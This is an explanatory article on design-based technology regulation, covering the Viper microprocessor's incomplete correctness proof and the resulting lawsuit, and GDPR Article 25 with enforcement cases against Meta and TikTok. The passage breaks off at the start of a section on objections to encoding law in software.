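# Design-based technology regulation and the duty to document design choices for AI products

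## What design-based regulation requires and where the "third generation" label comes from

Design-based regulation, or regulation by design, is law that requires a maker to meet legal requirements through a product's design, not only through how people use it. Such law often also requires a design record, which is any document in which the maker states its design choices and the reasons for them. With driverless cars, for example, this kind of law raises the question of whether the manufacturer must build the car to check that a sober passenger is aboard.

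Legislators wrote the ban on drunk driving for a human at the wheel, so it is unclear how it applies to a self-driving car. If the rule applies only to the people in the car, the manufacturer can leave compliance to them. If the car itself must keep the journey lawful, the manufacturer has to give it a way to detect a sober passenger and decide what it does when everyone aboard has been drinking. An engineer must choose between these readings before production starts, probably years before any court does.

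Legal scholars define design-based regulation slightly differently. In *Regulation by Design and the Governance of Technological Futures*, Almada (2023) defines it as regulators obliging the designers of digital systems to build specific legal requirements into the design. Van Cleynenbreugel (2021), in *EU By-Design Regulation in the Algorithmic Society*, puts more weight on the result. Under this definition, businesses must program their technology to comply with the law automatically, or almost automatically. In Almada's account, a statute first binds the designer, and the finished system then constrains its users. With a sober-passenger rule, for example, the statute would bind the manufacturer, and the car would not set off unless the rule was met.

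Van Cleynenbreugel traces design-based regulation to privacy by design, the engineering approach, named in the 1990s, of building privacy protection into systems from the start. Its weakness was that nobody had to follow it unless a law required it and an authority checked. The EU made it a legal duty for personal data in Article 25 of its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), under the name data protection by design.

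### The "third generation" passage

The label "third generation" appears in Lu, Yu, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Handling Inconsistent and Uncertain Legal Reasoning for AI Vehicles Design*, a workshop paper by researchers in law, logic and computer science, which is also where the sober-passenger question comes from. They had in mind the wave of lawmaking on self-driving cars, and especially the proposals of the Law Commissions, Britain's official law-reform bodies. (In one place they write "Law Societies", which are the solicitors' professional bodies.)

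Lu and colleagues wrote that proposals for design-based regulation regularly share two strategies. One is to ask for engineering solutions that show "provably (in the mathematical sense)" that the product will comply with the law. The other is to require developers and manufacturers to document and justify the design choices they made to achieve compliance. Lu and colleagues see the demand for proof as both an extension of privacy by design to other fields of engineering and a revival of a 1980s debate about the legal status of mathematical proofs of hardware and software, which involved the Viper microprocessor.

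They conclude that engineers with no legal training now have to consider legal issues at every step of development and design, then document and communicate their choices. An engineer who decides against a sobriety sensor would also have to document an interpretation of the drink-driving rule under which the car does not need one. Lu and colleagues propose software to help with this.

Yu, Lu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Cross-Border Legal Adaptation of Autonomous Vehicle Design based on Logic and Non-monotonic Reasoning* why the problem is especially clear with cars. In the traditional industry, designers are responsible for the vehicle and drivers for how it is driven. When software does the driving, part of the driver's responsibility moves to the designers, who then have to deal with traffic rules that used to concern drivers.

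The passage is a weak basis for any history of regulation, though. Lu and colleagues put "third generation" in quotation marks, and their introduction does not define a first or second generation. Its only example is a reform project that had produced proposals but no statute at the time. The passage also doesn't identify a law requiring a manufacturer to supply a mathematical proof before selling a car.

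Even the people who used the label did not keep it. In *Explaining Non-monotonic Normative Reasoning using Argumentation Theory with Deontic Logic*, Yu and Lu (2024) ask again whether a lone passenger must stay sober and stress the pressure on designers to explain their design choices, but their introduction does not mention generations. Neither does the introduction to *A Quantitative Legal Support System for Transnational Autonomous Vehicle Design* (2025), which extends the same line of software. There, Yu and colleagues write of "design-centric regulatory approaches" and cite the EU AI Act alongside the British proposals. They restate both strategies but make an important change, in that engineers must now "demonstrate" compliance and the mathematical sense is gone. Lachlan Urquhart, a co-author of the 2022 workshop paper, used more common wording in *Legal Provocations for HCI in the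 Design and Development of Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* (Urquhart, McGarry and Crabtree, 2022), which describes a "by design" trend from the GDPR to the AI Act.

The legal scholar Roger Brownsword uses a different numbering in *Law 3.0*. In Law 1.0, courts apply settled principles to new facts. Law 2.0 is a conversation about regulatory policy and purpose, and Law 3.0 brings in technological tools that support or replace legal rules. These ways of thinking about law exist side by side, so Law 1.0 and Law 2.0 cannot serve as the missing first and second generations.

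### Other ways to regulate the same product

A hiring tool that ranks job applicants for an employer helps show what is distinctive about design-based regulation. The demands below are illustrative and do not come from any particular statute.

| Approach | Whom it binds | What it might demand for the hiring tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Liability after harm | Whoever is legally responsible for the harm | Nothing before sale. A rejected applicant can sue, and a court decides whether the ranking was unlawful discrimination. |
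| Rules on use | The employer | Tell applicants that software ranks them, and have a person review every rejection. |
| Detailed technical prescription | The maker | Remove listed data fields, such as date of birth, and run a named statistical test before release. |
| Design-based regulation | The maker | Design the tool so that it does not discriminate unlawfully, choose the means of doing so, and record why those means are adequate. |

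The last two rows are the easiest to confuse, since both describe rules that bind the maker before anyone is hurt. Brad Templeton, who writes about self-driving cars, illustrates the difference with fire safety, where a rule can require that a product not cause fires or can specify the flame retardant. Older vehicle law often takes the second approach. *Smart Automotive Technology Adherence to the Law* (2021) cites the European directives on braking devices as part of a detailed set of rules on how manufacturers design and build vehicles.

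This difference also explains why design-based laws lead to so much documentation. An inspector can check for a named flame retardant by testing the material. When the law sets only a goal, the inspector can see the product and the result, but needs the maker's reasons to judge whether the chosen means were good enough.

Scholars disagree about what counts as design-based regulation. Van Cleynenbreugel includes a variant in which EU institutions write binding technical rules themselves, which comes close to prescription. The researchers Mahari and Pentland, quoted in Wladawsky-Berger (2024), use a narrower definition. They class the EU AI Act as regulation before market entry, contrast it with American liability after harm, and treat regulation by design as a third approach that embeds the regulator's objectives directly in the technology. Almada treats the AI Act as a by-design law, as do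 Urquhart and colleagues. The disagreement is over whether the code itself must carry out the legal rule or the law need only govern how the maker designs the product. The second, wider definition seems more useful, because very few legal duties are simple enough for code to carry out unaided.

Statutes also mix the approaches. The 2021 draft of the AI Act, on which Urquhart and colleagues based their analysis, placed its design requirements on the maker but also required users to suspend use of a system if they had reason to think it presented a risk.

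### Some working vocabulary

Suppose a software company wants to sell the hiring tool in the EU. Employment is one of the areas the AI Act treats as high-risk, so the Act's design requirements apply to the tool.

The company is the *provider*, meaning whoever develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. Under the draft that Urquhart and colleagues describe, an employer that changed the tool's intended purpose or substantially modified it would take on the provider's obligations.

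A *specification* is a written statement of what a product must do, exact enough for someone to check a design against it. For example, "If two applications differ only in the recorded sex of the applicant, the tool gives them the same score" is a specification, while "Do not discriminate" is too vague to be one.

A *standard* is a published technical document that sets out an agreed way of doing something. In the EU, private standardisation bodies write harmonised standards. Once the EU has cited a harmonised standard in its Official Journal, a company that follows it is legally presumed compliant. Van Cleynenbreugel contrasts this with the GDPR, under which following a standard does not automatically create this presumption.

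*Conformity assessment* is the procedure that shows whether a product meets its legal requirements. The provider sometimes carries it out alone, but in other cases an outside body must do it.

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The term is used more for cars than for hiring software. *Towards a Congruent Interpretation of Traffic Rules for Automated Driving* (Westhofen, Stierand, Becker and colleagues, 2022) says that an automated driving system must have a rigorous safety case to be approved for public roads, and that United Nations regulations require the developer to show that the system complies with local traffic rules.

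### Proof, tests and argument

A law that requires a company to "show" compliance could mean at least three things, which differ greatly in cost and in what they establish.

*Mathematical proof*, which engineers call formal verification, shows that a model of the design satisfies a written specification. The company could prove, for example, that an applicant's recorded sex never alters the score. Such a proof covers every possible application, but it does not show that the specification captures the law. Employment gaps or the name of a school may reveal an applicant's sex just as well, and a tool that relied on them could discriminate even though the proof was valid. Westhofen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, met the same difficulty when they translated part of the German road traffic act into formal rules. They call it the congruence problem, the question of whether a rule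 means the same in the system as it does in law.

*Test evidence* comes from running the product. The company could feed the tool several thousand past applications and compare how often it shortlists men and women. This test measures what the tool does, so it catches problems that a proof about one data field would miss. But it covers only the cases in the sample, and somebody still has to decide how large a difference the law allows.

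In a *reasoned argument*, the company connects such findings to the legal rule. It explains why these tests, on these data, give good reason to believe the tool is lawful, and why it rejected other designs. Yu and Lu propose that an explanation of this kind for a self-driving car should include the core reasoning for the chosen action, the reasons against the alternatives, and the legal or ethical principles behind the choice. It should also state plainly what is obligatory, optional or forbidden, and should not rest on statistics alone, which they consider insufficient to earn trust in a new and untested technology. Argument can deal with rules that are too vague for a proof, but a skilled writer can also use it to make a poor design sound reasonable.

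A safety case may draw on all three. Westhofen and colleagues list formal proofs and monitoring of the running system among the evidence used in a safety case.

On this view, the first of the two "third generation" strategies looks overstated. Lu and colleagues themselves argue that new technology makes legal categories unstable and open to revision. When the meaning of a rule is still in dispute, one can prove mathematically at most that a car complies with one reading of it. So they offer engineers a way to build arguments that could defend a design choice in court.

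### Four questions for comparing regimes

The most useful differences among design-based laws are in who interprets the law, what counts as showing compliance, who reads the record, and what happens if the record is wrong.

Almada argues that designers cannot comply with a general requirement without first deciding what it means, and so become rule-makers. The draft AI Act, for example, required a high-risk system to be accurate enough for its function. One designer might build the most accurate system possible, while another accepts lower accuracy to make the system easier for users to understand, and both might comply. Almada objects that designers make such choices without the procedures that bind a legislature. However, where companies rely on harmonised standards, a standardisation body does much of the interpreting. The EU training chapter *Regulating AI by Design* points out that under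 the GDPR this task falls to the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data.

The standard for showing compliance depends partly on the kind of rule. Almada gives the example of a platform that must remove hate speech automatically. Whether a post is hateful or a joke depends on context and changing social norms, so no designer can specify the right answer in advance. For rules like this, compliance means managing known risks, and any proof a regulator insisted on would establish something other than compliance with the rule.

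An assessor might read the record before the product is sold, an authority after a complaint, or a judge after an accident. Urquhart and colleagues report that, under the draft AI Act, an outside assessor could get full access to the training and test data and, on a reasoned request, the source code. If a provider assesses itself, there may be no outside reader until something goes wrong, so the provider has less reason to write the record carefully.

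A record may misdescribe the product, or it may describe the product accurately but rest on a mistaken view of the law. A car manufacturer might explain in good faith why it fitted no sobriety sensor, only for a court to decide that the drink-driving rule required one. The record could then be used as evidence that the manufacturer took care, or that it knew of the problem and chose to do nothing. Either way, the cars would still be on the road without the sensor. Almada warns that some digital systems run for decades and keep enforcing their designers' reading of the law after the law has changed, by which time the people who understood the design may have retired or died.

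## The Viper microprocessor, sold as proved correct

The Royal Signals and Radar Establishment (RSRE), a British Ministry of Defence laboratory at Malvern, designed the 32-bit Viper microprocessor in the 1980s for systems in which a fault could kill people. Lu and colleagues mention Viper only in passing in the workshop volume edited by Borges and colleagues. It deserves more attention because companies sold the chip on the strength of a mathematical proof, and one of them later sued the Ministry over it.

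John Kershaw, one of Viper's three designers, explained in *The VIPER Microprocessor* (1987) that they built it because ordinary microprocessors were too complex for anyone to specify fully, and an exhaustive test of even the simplest would take billions of years. The designers therefore left out interrupts and floating-point arithmetic, and made the processor stop when a signed sum overflowed instead of carrying on with a wrong number. They also made the design partly public, since regulators such as the Civil Aviation Authority insisted on seeing how makers designed and manufactured safety-critical systems.

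Proof also attracted political interest. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie reports in *Knowing Machines* that in 1986 a Cabinet Office advisory council suggested that mathematical proof should eventually become mandatory for any system whose failure could cause more than ten deaths. This closely resembles the first of the two "third generation" strategies that Lu and colleagues set out 36 years later.

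### Four descriptions of one chip

A direct proof from specification to circuit was beyond the methods of the time. The designers instead described Viper at four levels of detail and planned to prove that each level correctly implemented the one above:

- The top-level specification gives the contents of the registers and memory after each instruction.
- The major-state machine breaks an instruction into steps, such as fetching it and reading from memory.
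- The block model shows the main components and their connections. One of these is the arithmetic-logic unit (ALU), which adds and compares numbers.
- The gate-level design is detailed enough for a manufacturer to make the chip.

John Cullyer, who led the team, first linked the top two levels with a pencil-and-paper proof that took three weeks. RSRE then hired the University of Cambridge, where Avra Cohn redid the proof with a theorem prover, a program that makes every logical step explicit. *A proof of correctness of the Viper microprocessor* (Cohn, 1987) reports the new proof, which took six months and more than a million steps. Cohn found that the major-state description was wrong, so Cullyer's proof could not have been valid. In one place, the description checked for an illegal instruction by looking at the previous instruction instead of the one just fetched.

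Cohn corrected the errors and finished the proof, but it would have succeeded even if Viper added numbers incorrectly. Cohn explains in *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* that both levels represented the ALU by the same expression, so the proof never had to work out what that expression did.

The block model was harder. RSRE had supplied it partly as a drawing, and Cohn had to turn the drawing into logic, guessing some connections from matching names. The first attempt had two lines swapped but still gave plausible results, and Cohn noticed the mistake only later, during an unsystematic inspection. Cohn then derived what the block model did for every instruction, but did not complete the last task, proving that these results matched the top-level specification. This work also bypassed the major-state machine, so the one finished proof was no longer part of the chain.

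NASA commissioned an outside review from Computational Logic, a Texas firm. *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor* (Brock and Hunt, 1991) examines each step in the chain and quotes Cohn's assessment that the block model's additions, subtractions and comparisons were "neither obviously correct nor incorrect".

Below the block model, RSRE relied on a kind of simulation it called intelligent exhaustion. If one input to an AND gate is 0, the output is 0 whatever the other input is, so a single test can cover two cases. A set of such tests that covers every combination of inputs is as good as testing each combination separately. RSRE used more than 6,000 test patterns but, as Brock and Hunt point out, never proved that they covered every combination. It also simulated the 32-bit ALU only as eight separate 4-bit slices, and relied on ordinary engineering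 arguments for the ALU as a whole.

| Link | What people did | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Designers' intentions to top-level specification | The designers wrote the specification | No proof possible |
| Top-level specification to major-state machine | Cohn completed a machine-checked proof | Proved, but without examining the arithmetic |
| Top-level specification to block model | Cohn derived the block model's results but did not finish the comparison | Not proved |
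| Block model to gate-level design | RSRE ran simulations | Tested, with no proof of full coverage |
| Gate-level design to physical chip | RSRE and the manufacturers tested chips | Only testing possible |

Brock and Hunt concluded that Viper "has not been formally verified", though they accepted that RSRE had simulated it extensively. Their firm was developing a verified processor, so they had a stake in the question. But Cohn had already reached much the same conclusion, and MacKenzie reports that Cullyer wrote "agreed" repeatedly in the margin of a draft. In a foreword to the review, Kershaw also accepted that the proof was incomplete. Kershaw added that in August 1989 RSRE had used a newer method to recheck the low-level design of a later version, and had confirmed all of it except some comparators with too many inputs to analyse.

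Even a complete chain would have covered only the behaviour in the top-level specification, which left out some of the safety features. For example, Viper was supposed to stop if the memory failed to respond in time, but the specification did not include this, and Cohn had to assume that the memory always responded in time.

Brock and Hunt found a subtler omission in the arithmetic. The specification defined addition as an operation on strings of bits and did not cover signed numbers. In 4-bit arithmetic, 0111 plus 0001 gives 1000, which is 8 as an unsigned number but −8 as a signed one. So nobody could prove from the formal specification that the chip stopped exactly when a signed sum was too large, although its designers had promised this in plain English.

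### The dispute with Charter Technologies

The claim of proof began at RSRE. MacKenzie quotes a paper from the end of 1986 in which the team described using formal methods to prove that the gate-level design conformed to the specification, but made clear that part of the proof was unfinished. By December 1987 Charter Technologies, a small English firm that sold Viper development tools, was advertising "a formal specification and a proof that the chip conforms to it", without that qualification. Cohn found the same claim on the registration form for a symposium at RSRE.

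In April 1988, a defence minister told Parliament that he expected critical defence equipment to use Viper from the early 1990s (Hansard, 1988). Cohn delivered the critical report on the block model to RSRE the following month. Charter later said it did not see the report until mid-1989.

Viper sold poorly, partly because of doubts about the proof. MacKenzie notes that it was also too slow and simple for many applications, and that customers preferred processors whose bugs they already knew. One of the few buyers was Teknis, an Australian company developing a control system for railway crossings. In July 1990 the trade paper *Computer Weekly* reported that Teknis was threatening to sue both the Ministry and Charter for misrepresentation. The Ministry replied that it was a matter of how one interpreted the words. Windley (1990) forwarded the article to a mailing list as *VIPER info from COMP.RISKS*.

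Charter began a High Court case against the Ministry in January 1991. Part of its complaint was that the Ministry had misrepresented Viper by describing the design as proved. The Ministry contested this, and in May a minister told Parliament that there was "debate among theoreticians" about how far Viper could be called proved. The minister also said that nobody had found an error in the design and that no safety-critical system under the Ministry's control was using the chip (Hansard, 1991). MacKenzie knows of no bug in the chips either, and the case concerned what the sellers had said rather than any accident or malfunction.

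Charter went into liquidation before the trial, so the court never ruled. The 1980s debate that Lu and colleagues recall therefore left no precedent on what a maker promises when it calls a design "proved".

A judge would have had to choose between two ideas of proof. In the strict sense, a proof is a sequence of formulas in which each is either an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a mechanical rule. After the case collapsed, Martyn Thomas, the head of a software company, argued that most of mathematics would fail this test, and that the less formal proofs mathematicians accept should be enough for engineers. Thomas is right about mathematics, but his argument would probably not have justified the advertisement, because missing steps were a bigger problem in Viper's proof than informal ones. The Ministry had also weakened his position in April 1991, while the lawsuit was pending, by issuing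 an interim standard for safety-critical software that did not accept a "rigorous argument" as a substitute for a formal proof.

The technical records disclosed more of the proof's limits than the advertising did. Kershaw's 1987 report overstated what the team had proved, but it also warned that one cannot prove anything about a physical chip in the mathematical sense. Cohn stated every assumption. These assumptions appear as explicit conditions in a formal theorem, but are easy to omit from a summary for a customer. Cohn proposed that anyone who calls a system verified should state which levels they compared, which behaviour they left out and what they assumed. This would be a sensible minimum for any design record that relies on a proof.

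### The gaps at either end

Cohn's more general point was that a proof cannot cover the designers' intentions or the physical device. If a design is meant to comply with a law, the first limit means that a proof cannot show that the specification matches the law, as with the hiring tool.

Suppose a regulation forbids a two-hook hoist from lifting more than 7 tonnes. The engineers write a specification that requires the motor to stop if the readings from the two hooks add up to more than 7. Each hook's sensor reports a whole number from 0 to 7, so there are 64 possible pairs of readings, of which 28 add up to more than 7. The engineers prove that their circuit design stops the motor for exactly those 28 pairs.

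The engineers, however, took "load" to mean cargo, so they set the sensors to subtract the weight of the chains. The hoist lifts 7 tonnes of cargo on a tonne of chain, and a court later decides that the load includes the chains, so the lift was illegal even though the hoist met its specification.

Now suppose the engineers correct this, but one of the hoists leaves the factory with a broken wire, so that the first bit from the left-hand sensor always arrives as 0. With 4 tonnes on each hook, the left-hand reading should be 100 (4 in binary), but it arrives as 000. The circuit adds 0 and 4, and the hoist lifts 8 tonnes. The proof is still valid, because it was about a design in which the wire worked.

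To address the second gap, RSRE had two manufacturers make the chip using different processes, and the later version could run in pairs that checked each other. The first gap has no similar remedy, because two teams that misread the law in the same way will build in the same mistake.

Even a limited proof, though, is stronger evidence than testing alone for what it covers. Engineers could test all 64 cases for the hoist, but an adder for 32-bit numbers has 2<sup>64</sup> possible pairs of inputs, about 1.8 × 10<sup>19</sup>. A proof can cover every pair, while testing them all at a billion a second would take about 585 years.

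Viper's own history supports this only in part. Cohn's machine-checked proof exposed errors that Cullyer had missed by hand, but they were in a description that played no part in making the chips. RSRE's simulations, which were less rigorous, found errors in the early gate-level designs. How close the model is to the product seems to matter at least as much as how rigorous the proof is. Cohn, who claimed no expertise in reliability, guessed that proofs about such abstract designs still contributed fairly little to the safety of real systems, which also depends on mechanical parts and trained staff.

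Engineers can prove far more today. *Microcode Verification*, by Davis, Slobodova and Swords, describes a method developed at the chip company Centaur Technology for verifying microcode, the layer of instructions inside a processor that controls its hardware. In 2009 researchers in Australia completed a machine-checked proof that the main code of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, met its specification, although about 8,700 lines of code took some 200,000 lines of proof and roughly 20 person-years. The properties that can be proved about neural networks are usually narrower, for example that no change below a certain size to a given image will alter how the network classifies it. In 2025 and 2026 AI systems became much better at writing formal proofs, which reduces the labour that made projects like seL4 so expensive. Nobody needs to trust the AI system, because a separate program checks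 every step of the proof, but only against the specification it is given. AI can help draft the specification too, but a court would still have to decide whether "load" includes the chains.

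## Data protection by design under Article 25 of the GDPR

Article 25 of the GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, obliges organisations to build legal principles into the systems they use, whereas no law obliged Viper's designers to prove anything. But Article 25 requires only "appropriate" measures, and an organisation can comply without a mathematical proof.

### From engineering idea to legal duty

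In 1995 the privacy commissioner's office in Ontario, Canada, and the Dutch data protection authority published *Privacy-Enhancing Technologies: The Path to Anonymity*. They asked how often an information system needs to identify people. Their main proposal was an "identity protector", a component that replaces a person's name with a pseudonym before the data reach the rest of the system. A library has to know who holds an overdue book, but its software can count loans using only card numbers.

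Ann Cavoukian, who worked on the report and later became Ontario's commissioner, developed this into privacy by design and published seven principles for it in 2009. Under these principles, designers should prevent privacy problems instead of repairing them, make privacy the default setting and embed it in the design. They should also protect data from collection to deletion, keep their practices open to inspection and put the user's interests first. Her most contentious principle was that designers can do all this without sacrificing anything else the system does.

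Privacy commissioners from around the world endorsed privacy by design in 2010. Seda Gürses, Carmela Troncoso and Claudia Diaz of KU Leuven argued in *Engineering Privacy by Design* (2011) that its principles were vague and left many questions open for anyone building a system. They recommended starting from data minimisation, which means collecting and keeping no more personal data than the purpose needs.

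A German law of 1997 had already made a version of the idea binding by requiring online services to design and choose their equipment so as to collect as little personal data as possible. The EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive mentioned protective measures "at the time of the design", but only in a recital, a non-binding introductory passage that explains the law. The GDPR gave the idea its own article. Bygrave (2017), in *Data Protection by Design and by Default*, finds considerably stronger support for the approach in the GDPR than in the Directive.

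The idea changed along the way. Cavoukian denied that privacy involves a trade-off, whereas Article 25 expects organisations to take cost into account.

### What the article requires

A dental clinic that buys booking software is the controller of its patients' data, because it decides why and how to process that data. Article 25(1) of the GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679*, 2016) requires the clinic to adopt technical and organisational measures that implement the data protection principles, including fairness, accuracy, security and data minimisation.

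The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, gives the fullest official reading of the duty in its *Guidelines 4/2019 on Article 25 Data Protection by Design and by Default* (2020). The guidelines show how regulators are likely to apply the law, but a court can disagree with them. According to the EDPB, Article 25 does not prescribe any particular measure, and anything from advanced technology to basic staff training can qualify if it works. The clinic could keep treatment notes separate from the appointment list, which is a technical measure, and teach receptionists not to discuss treatments at the front desk, which is an organisational one.

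Article 25(1) lists the factors that the controller must weigh when it chooses its measures:

- The *state of the art* means the most effective technology available on the market. It keeps moving, so encryption that was good enough when the clinic opened may not be good enough now.
- *Cost* includes staff time as well as money. The clinic may choose the cheaper of two measures that both work.
- The *nature, scope, context and purposes* of the processing include how sensitive the data are, how many people they concern and what those people would expect.
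- *Risk* means the likelihood and severity of harm to people's rights. The clinic has to consider what a leak would do to its patients, and not only to its own reputation.

The EDPB maintains that a controller's measures must prevent violations of the principles "independent of cost", so a clinic that cannot afford any effective measure should not process the data. The wording of Article 25 is less clear, since it lists cost alongside risk.

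The duty applies from the time the controller decides how it will process the data, which for the clinic includes choosing the software, and continues throughout the processing. During processing, the clinic has to keep checking that its measures still work. Systems older than the GDPR are not exempt. If the clinic cannot make an old patient database comply, the EDPB's position is that it must stop using the database for personal data.

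Article 25(2) adds a separate duty on defaults. Unless somebody chooses otherwise, the controller may process only the personal data it needs for each specific purpose. This limits how much data it collects, what it does with the data, how long it keeps the data and who can see the data. For example, if receptionists need only names and appointment times, their accounts should not give them access to treatment notes by default. The controller must also not make personal data available to an indefinite number of people unless the person concerned has acted to allow it. Article 25(2) does not repeat the factors listed in Article 25(1), although the EDPB applies them to default settings too.

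### Showing that the measures work

Article 25 does not itself require controllers to document design choices, but other GDPR provisions give them reason to. Article 5(2) makes the controller responsible for complying with the data protection principles and for being able to demonstrate compliance, and Article 24(1) requires measures that enable the controller to demonstrate it. The EDPB concludes that a controller should document its measures and be able to show that they are effective. To show this, the controller can use an indicator, such as the number of complaints, or explain why it judged the measures to be good enough. A clinic, for example, might count how often staff open the records of patients they are not treating.

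The GDPR's closest equivalent to a design record is the data protection impact assessment, which Article 35 requires before processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. The controller must describe the processing, assess whether it is necessary and proportionate and what risks it poses, and set out the measures planned to address those risks. If a high risk would remain, the controller must consult the regulator before starting. The GDPR does not require the controller to publish the assessment or explain which other designs it rejected. For lower-risk processing, the controller decides how much of its reasoning to write down.

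A controller can still be fined heavily for failing to demonstrate compliance. Ireland's Data Protection Commission is the lead regulator for Meta, Facebook's owner, whose European headquarters are in Dublin. In its 2022 decision, *In the matter of Meta Platforms Ireland Limited*, it fined the company €17 million after examining twelve data breaches. According to the regulator's announcement, reprinted in ComplexDiscovery's *A Fine Irish Day?*, Meta did not have measures that would let it "readily demonstrate" the security it had in practice. The inquiry also covered the GDPR's duties to keep data secure, but the infringements the regulator announced were of Articles 5(2) and 24(1), the duties to demonstrate compliance.

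The maximum fines also differ. A breach of Article 25 can be fined up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The limits are twice as high for breaching the Article 5 principles, which include the duty to demonstrate compliance.

### The maker of the software

Article 25 binds a clinic that uses booking software but not the company that wrote it. Recital 78 only provides that producers "should be encouraged" to consider data protection when designing products, and as Taylor Wessing's *Data protection by design and default* points out, recitals have no legal force. A vendor that hosts patient data on the clinic's behalf has some duties of its own under the GDPR, including security, but Article 25 does not apply to it either.

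According to Morgan Lewis' *The eData Guide to GDPR*, the EDPB's predecessor had asked for privacy by design and by default to bind technology designers and producers as well as controllers. The legislators chose not to include designers and producers.

The EDPB tries to close the gap through controllers' purchasing decisions. It advises them to avoid suppliers whose products do not support compliance, to switch off functions that have no legal basis, and to require suppliers by contract to report changes in the state of the art. A national health service can probably insist on such terms, but a dental clinic usually has to accept the product as it is. If every affordable package lacks a way to delete old records, the clinic carries the legal risk for a design it could not inspect or change.

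Other EU laws bind makers more directly. The AI Act puts its design duties on the provider. The Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 requires manufacturers of connected products to limit the data their products process to what is necessary for their intended purpose. Its main obligations are due to apply from December 2027. Neither law makes producers in general responsible for the other data protection principles.

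### The "View As" decision

The gap did not matter in Facebook's case, because Meta both built and ran the service. In December 2024 the Irish regulator fined Meta €251 million over a flaw in "View As", a privacy feature that let people see their own profile as someone else would.

The flaw needed three bugs. Pedro Canahuati, a Facebook vice president of engineering, described them in technical details that the company added to Rosen's *Security Update* (2018), its announcement of the breach. Suppose an attacker used View As to see how their profile looked to a friend called Ben:

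1. The page should have been for viewing only, but it still contained a box for birthday wishes, which offered to post a video.
2. The video uploader, which Facebook had introduced in July 2017, created an access token, a digital key that keeps someone logged in. This token had all the permissions of the Facebook mobile app.
3. The uploader created the token for Ben instead of the attacker.

The token then appeared in the page's code, where the attacker could copy it and log in as Ben. From Ben's account, the attacker could do the same to Ben's friends, and so on.

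Between 14 and 28 September 2018, attackers used scripts to repeat these steps and gained access to about 29 million accounts, some 3 million of them in the European Economic Area. The information affected included phone numbers, locations, religion and children's data (Irish Data Protection Commission, 2024). Facebook's security staff noticed an unusual rise in video uploads, removed the function and reported the breach on 28 September.

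The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Inquiries into Meta Platforms Ireland Limited (Token Breach)* sets out the findings of two separate decisions:

| GDPR provision | What the regulator found | Fine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Article 25(1), design | Meta did not take appropriate measures to secure the processing against attack, and did not use more suitable alternatives | €130 million |
| Article 25(2), defaults | The tokens gave broader access to personal data than their purpose needed | €110 million |
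| Article 33(3), notification | Meta left out details of the breach that it could and should have given the regulator | €8 million |
| Article 33(5), breach records | Meta did not document the facts of the breach at the time | €3 million |

The regulator used "default" more broadly than its everyday meaning when it treated the token's permissions as one, since no user ever saw a setting for them. This fits the EDPB's view that the term covers any configuration affecting access to personal data. The finding on defaults also has the clearest lesson for engineers. If the token had allowed its holder only to upload a video, the same three bugs might have let an attacker post a video as Ben, but not take over Ben's account.

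About 96% of the total fine was for the two Article 25 infringements, and only about 1% was for the missing records, which concerned the breach rather than the design. Article 33(5) requires a controller to record what happened in a breach, what effects the breach had and what the controller did in response, so that the regulator can check compliance. Neither decision fined Meta for failing to explain why its uploader created such powerful tokens.

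A better design record might not have prevented the breach. To do so, it would have had to cover how the video uploader and View As worked together, because two of the bugs were in the uploader and the third was in View As. An engineer who documented only the uploader could easily have missed what it would do inside View As.

The uploader also came out ten months before the GDPR took effect, so the duty to keep reviewing a system in use was at least as relevant as the duty to design it well at the outset. The regulator issued its decisions more than six years after the breach, although no other European regulator objected to its drafts. Meta told Silicon Republic that it had acted immediately to fix the problem and had informed the people affected.

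### Other fines and recent changes

In an earlier case, Facebook's tools worked as designed, but the company had not done enough to stop people from abusing them. The EDPB's *Irish Supervisory Authority announces decision in Facebook "Data Scraping" inquiry* (2022) reports fines of €265 million under both paragraphs of Article 25. People had used tools for finding friends to match phone numbers with profiles on a huge scale.

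In September 2023 the Irish regulator fined TikTok €345 million for several infringements, again including breaches of Article 25(1) and 25(2). TikTok had made the accounts of users aged 13 to 17 public by default, so anyone could see what they posted. This is much closer to what most people understand by a default setting, and an inspector could have found it by opening an account.

The EU's Court of Justice gave the most important recent ruling on the duty in December 2025, in *Russmedia*. Somebody had posted an advertisement on a Romanian online marketplace that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services, with her photographs and phone number. The Court held that the marketplace's operator was a controller of the personal data in the advertisement. Relying partly on Article 25, it required such operators to identify advertisements containing sensitive data before publication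 and to check whether the advertiser is the person described. If not, the operator must refuse the advertisement unless the advertiser can show that person's explicit consent or another legal ground. The ruling is much more prescriptive than the EDPB's guidelines, which leave the choice of measures to the controller.

Britain, which kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, amended Article 25 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the amended article, online services that children are likely to use must take children's needs into account when they choose their data protection measures.

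The European Commission proposed amending the GDPR in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* describes changes to matters such as the definition of personal data, breach notification and automated decisions, but no rewrite of Article 25. Still, a narrower definition of personal data would take some processing outside the GDPR, and therefore outside Article 25. The Commission also wants a uniform approach to impact assessments, as McDermott's *EU Proposes Major GDPR and Data Act Reforms* explains. This could make the assessments easier to compare.

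The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced in October 2026 that member states had agreed their negotiating position. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that they want to keep the existing definition of personal data. They still have to negotiate with the European Parliament, whose members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*. The Verbraucherzentrale Bundesverband, a German consumer federation, proposes in *Digital Omnibus* to make manufacturers accountable for data protection by design. This would change the position of the clinic's software supplier more than anything in the Commission's proposal.

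### Objections to building the law into software

Suppose an online shop writes software to answer customers' requests to erase their data. The GDPR lets the shop refuse a request if it needs the data for a legal claim. The designers decide that the software should refuse any customer with an unpaid invoice.

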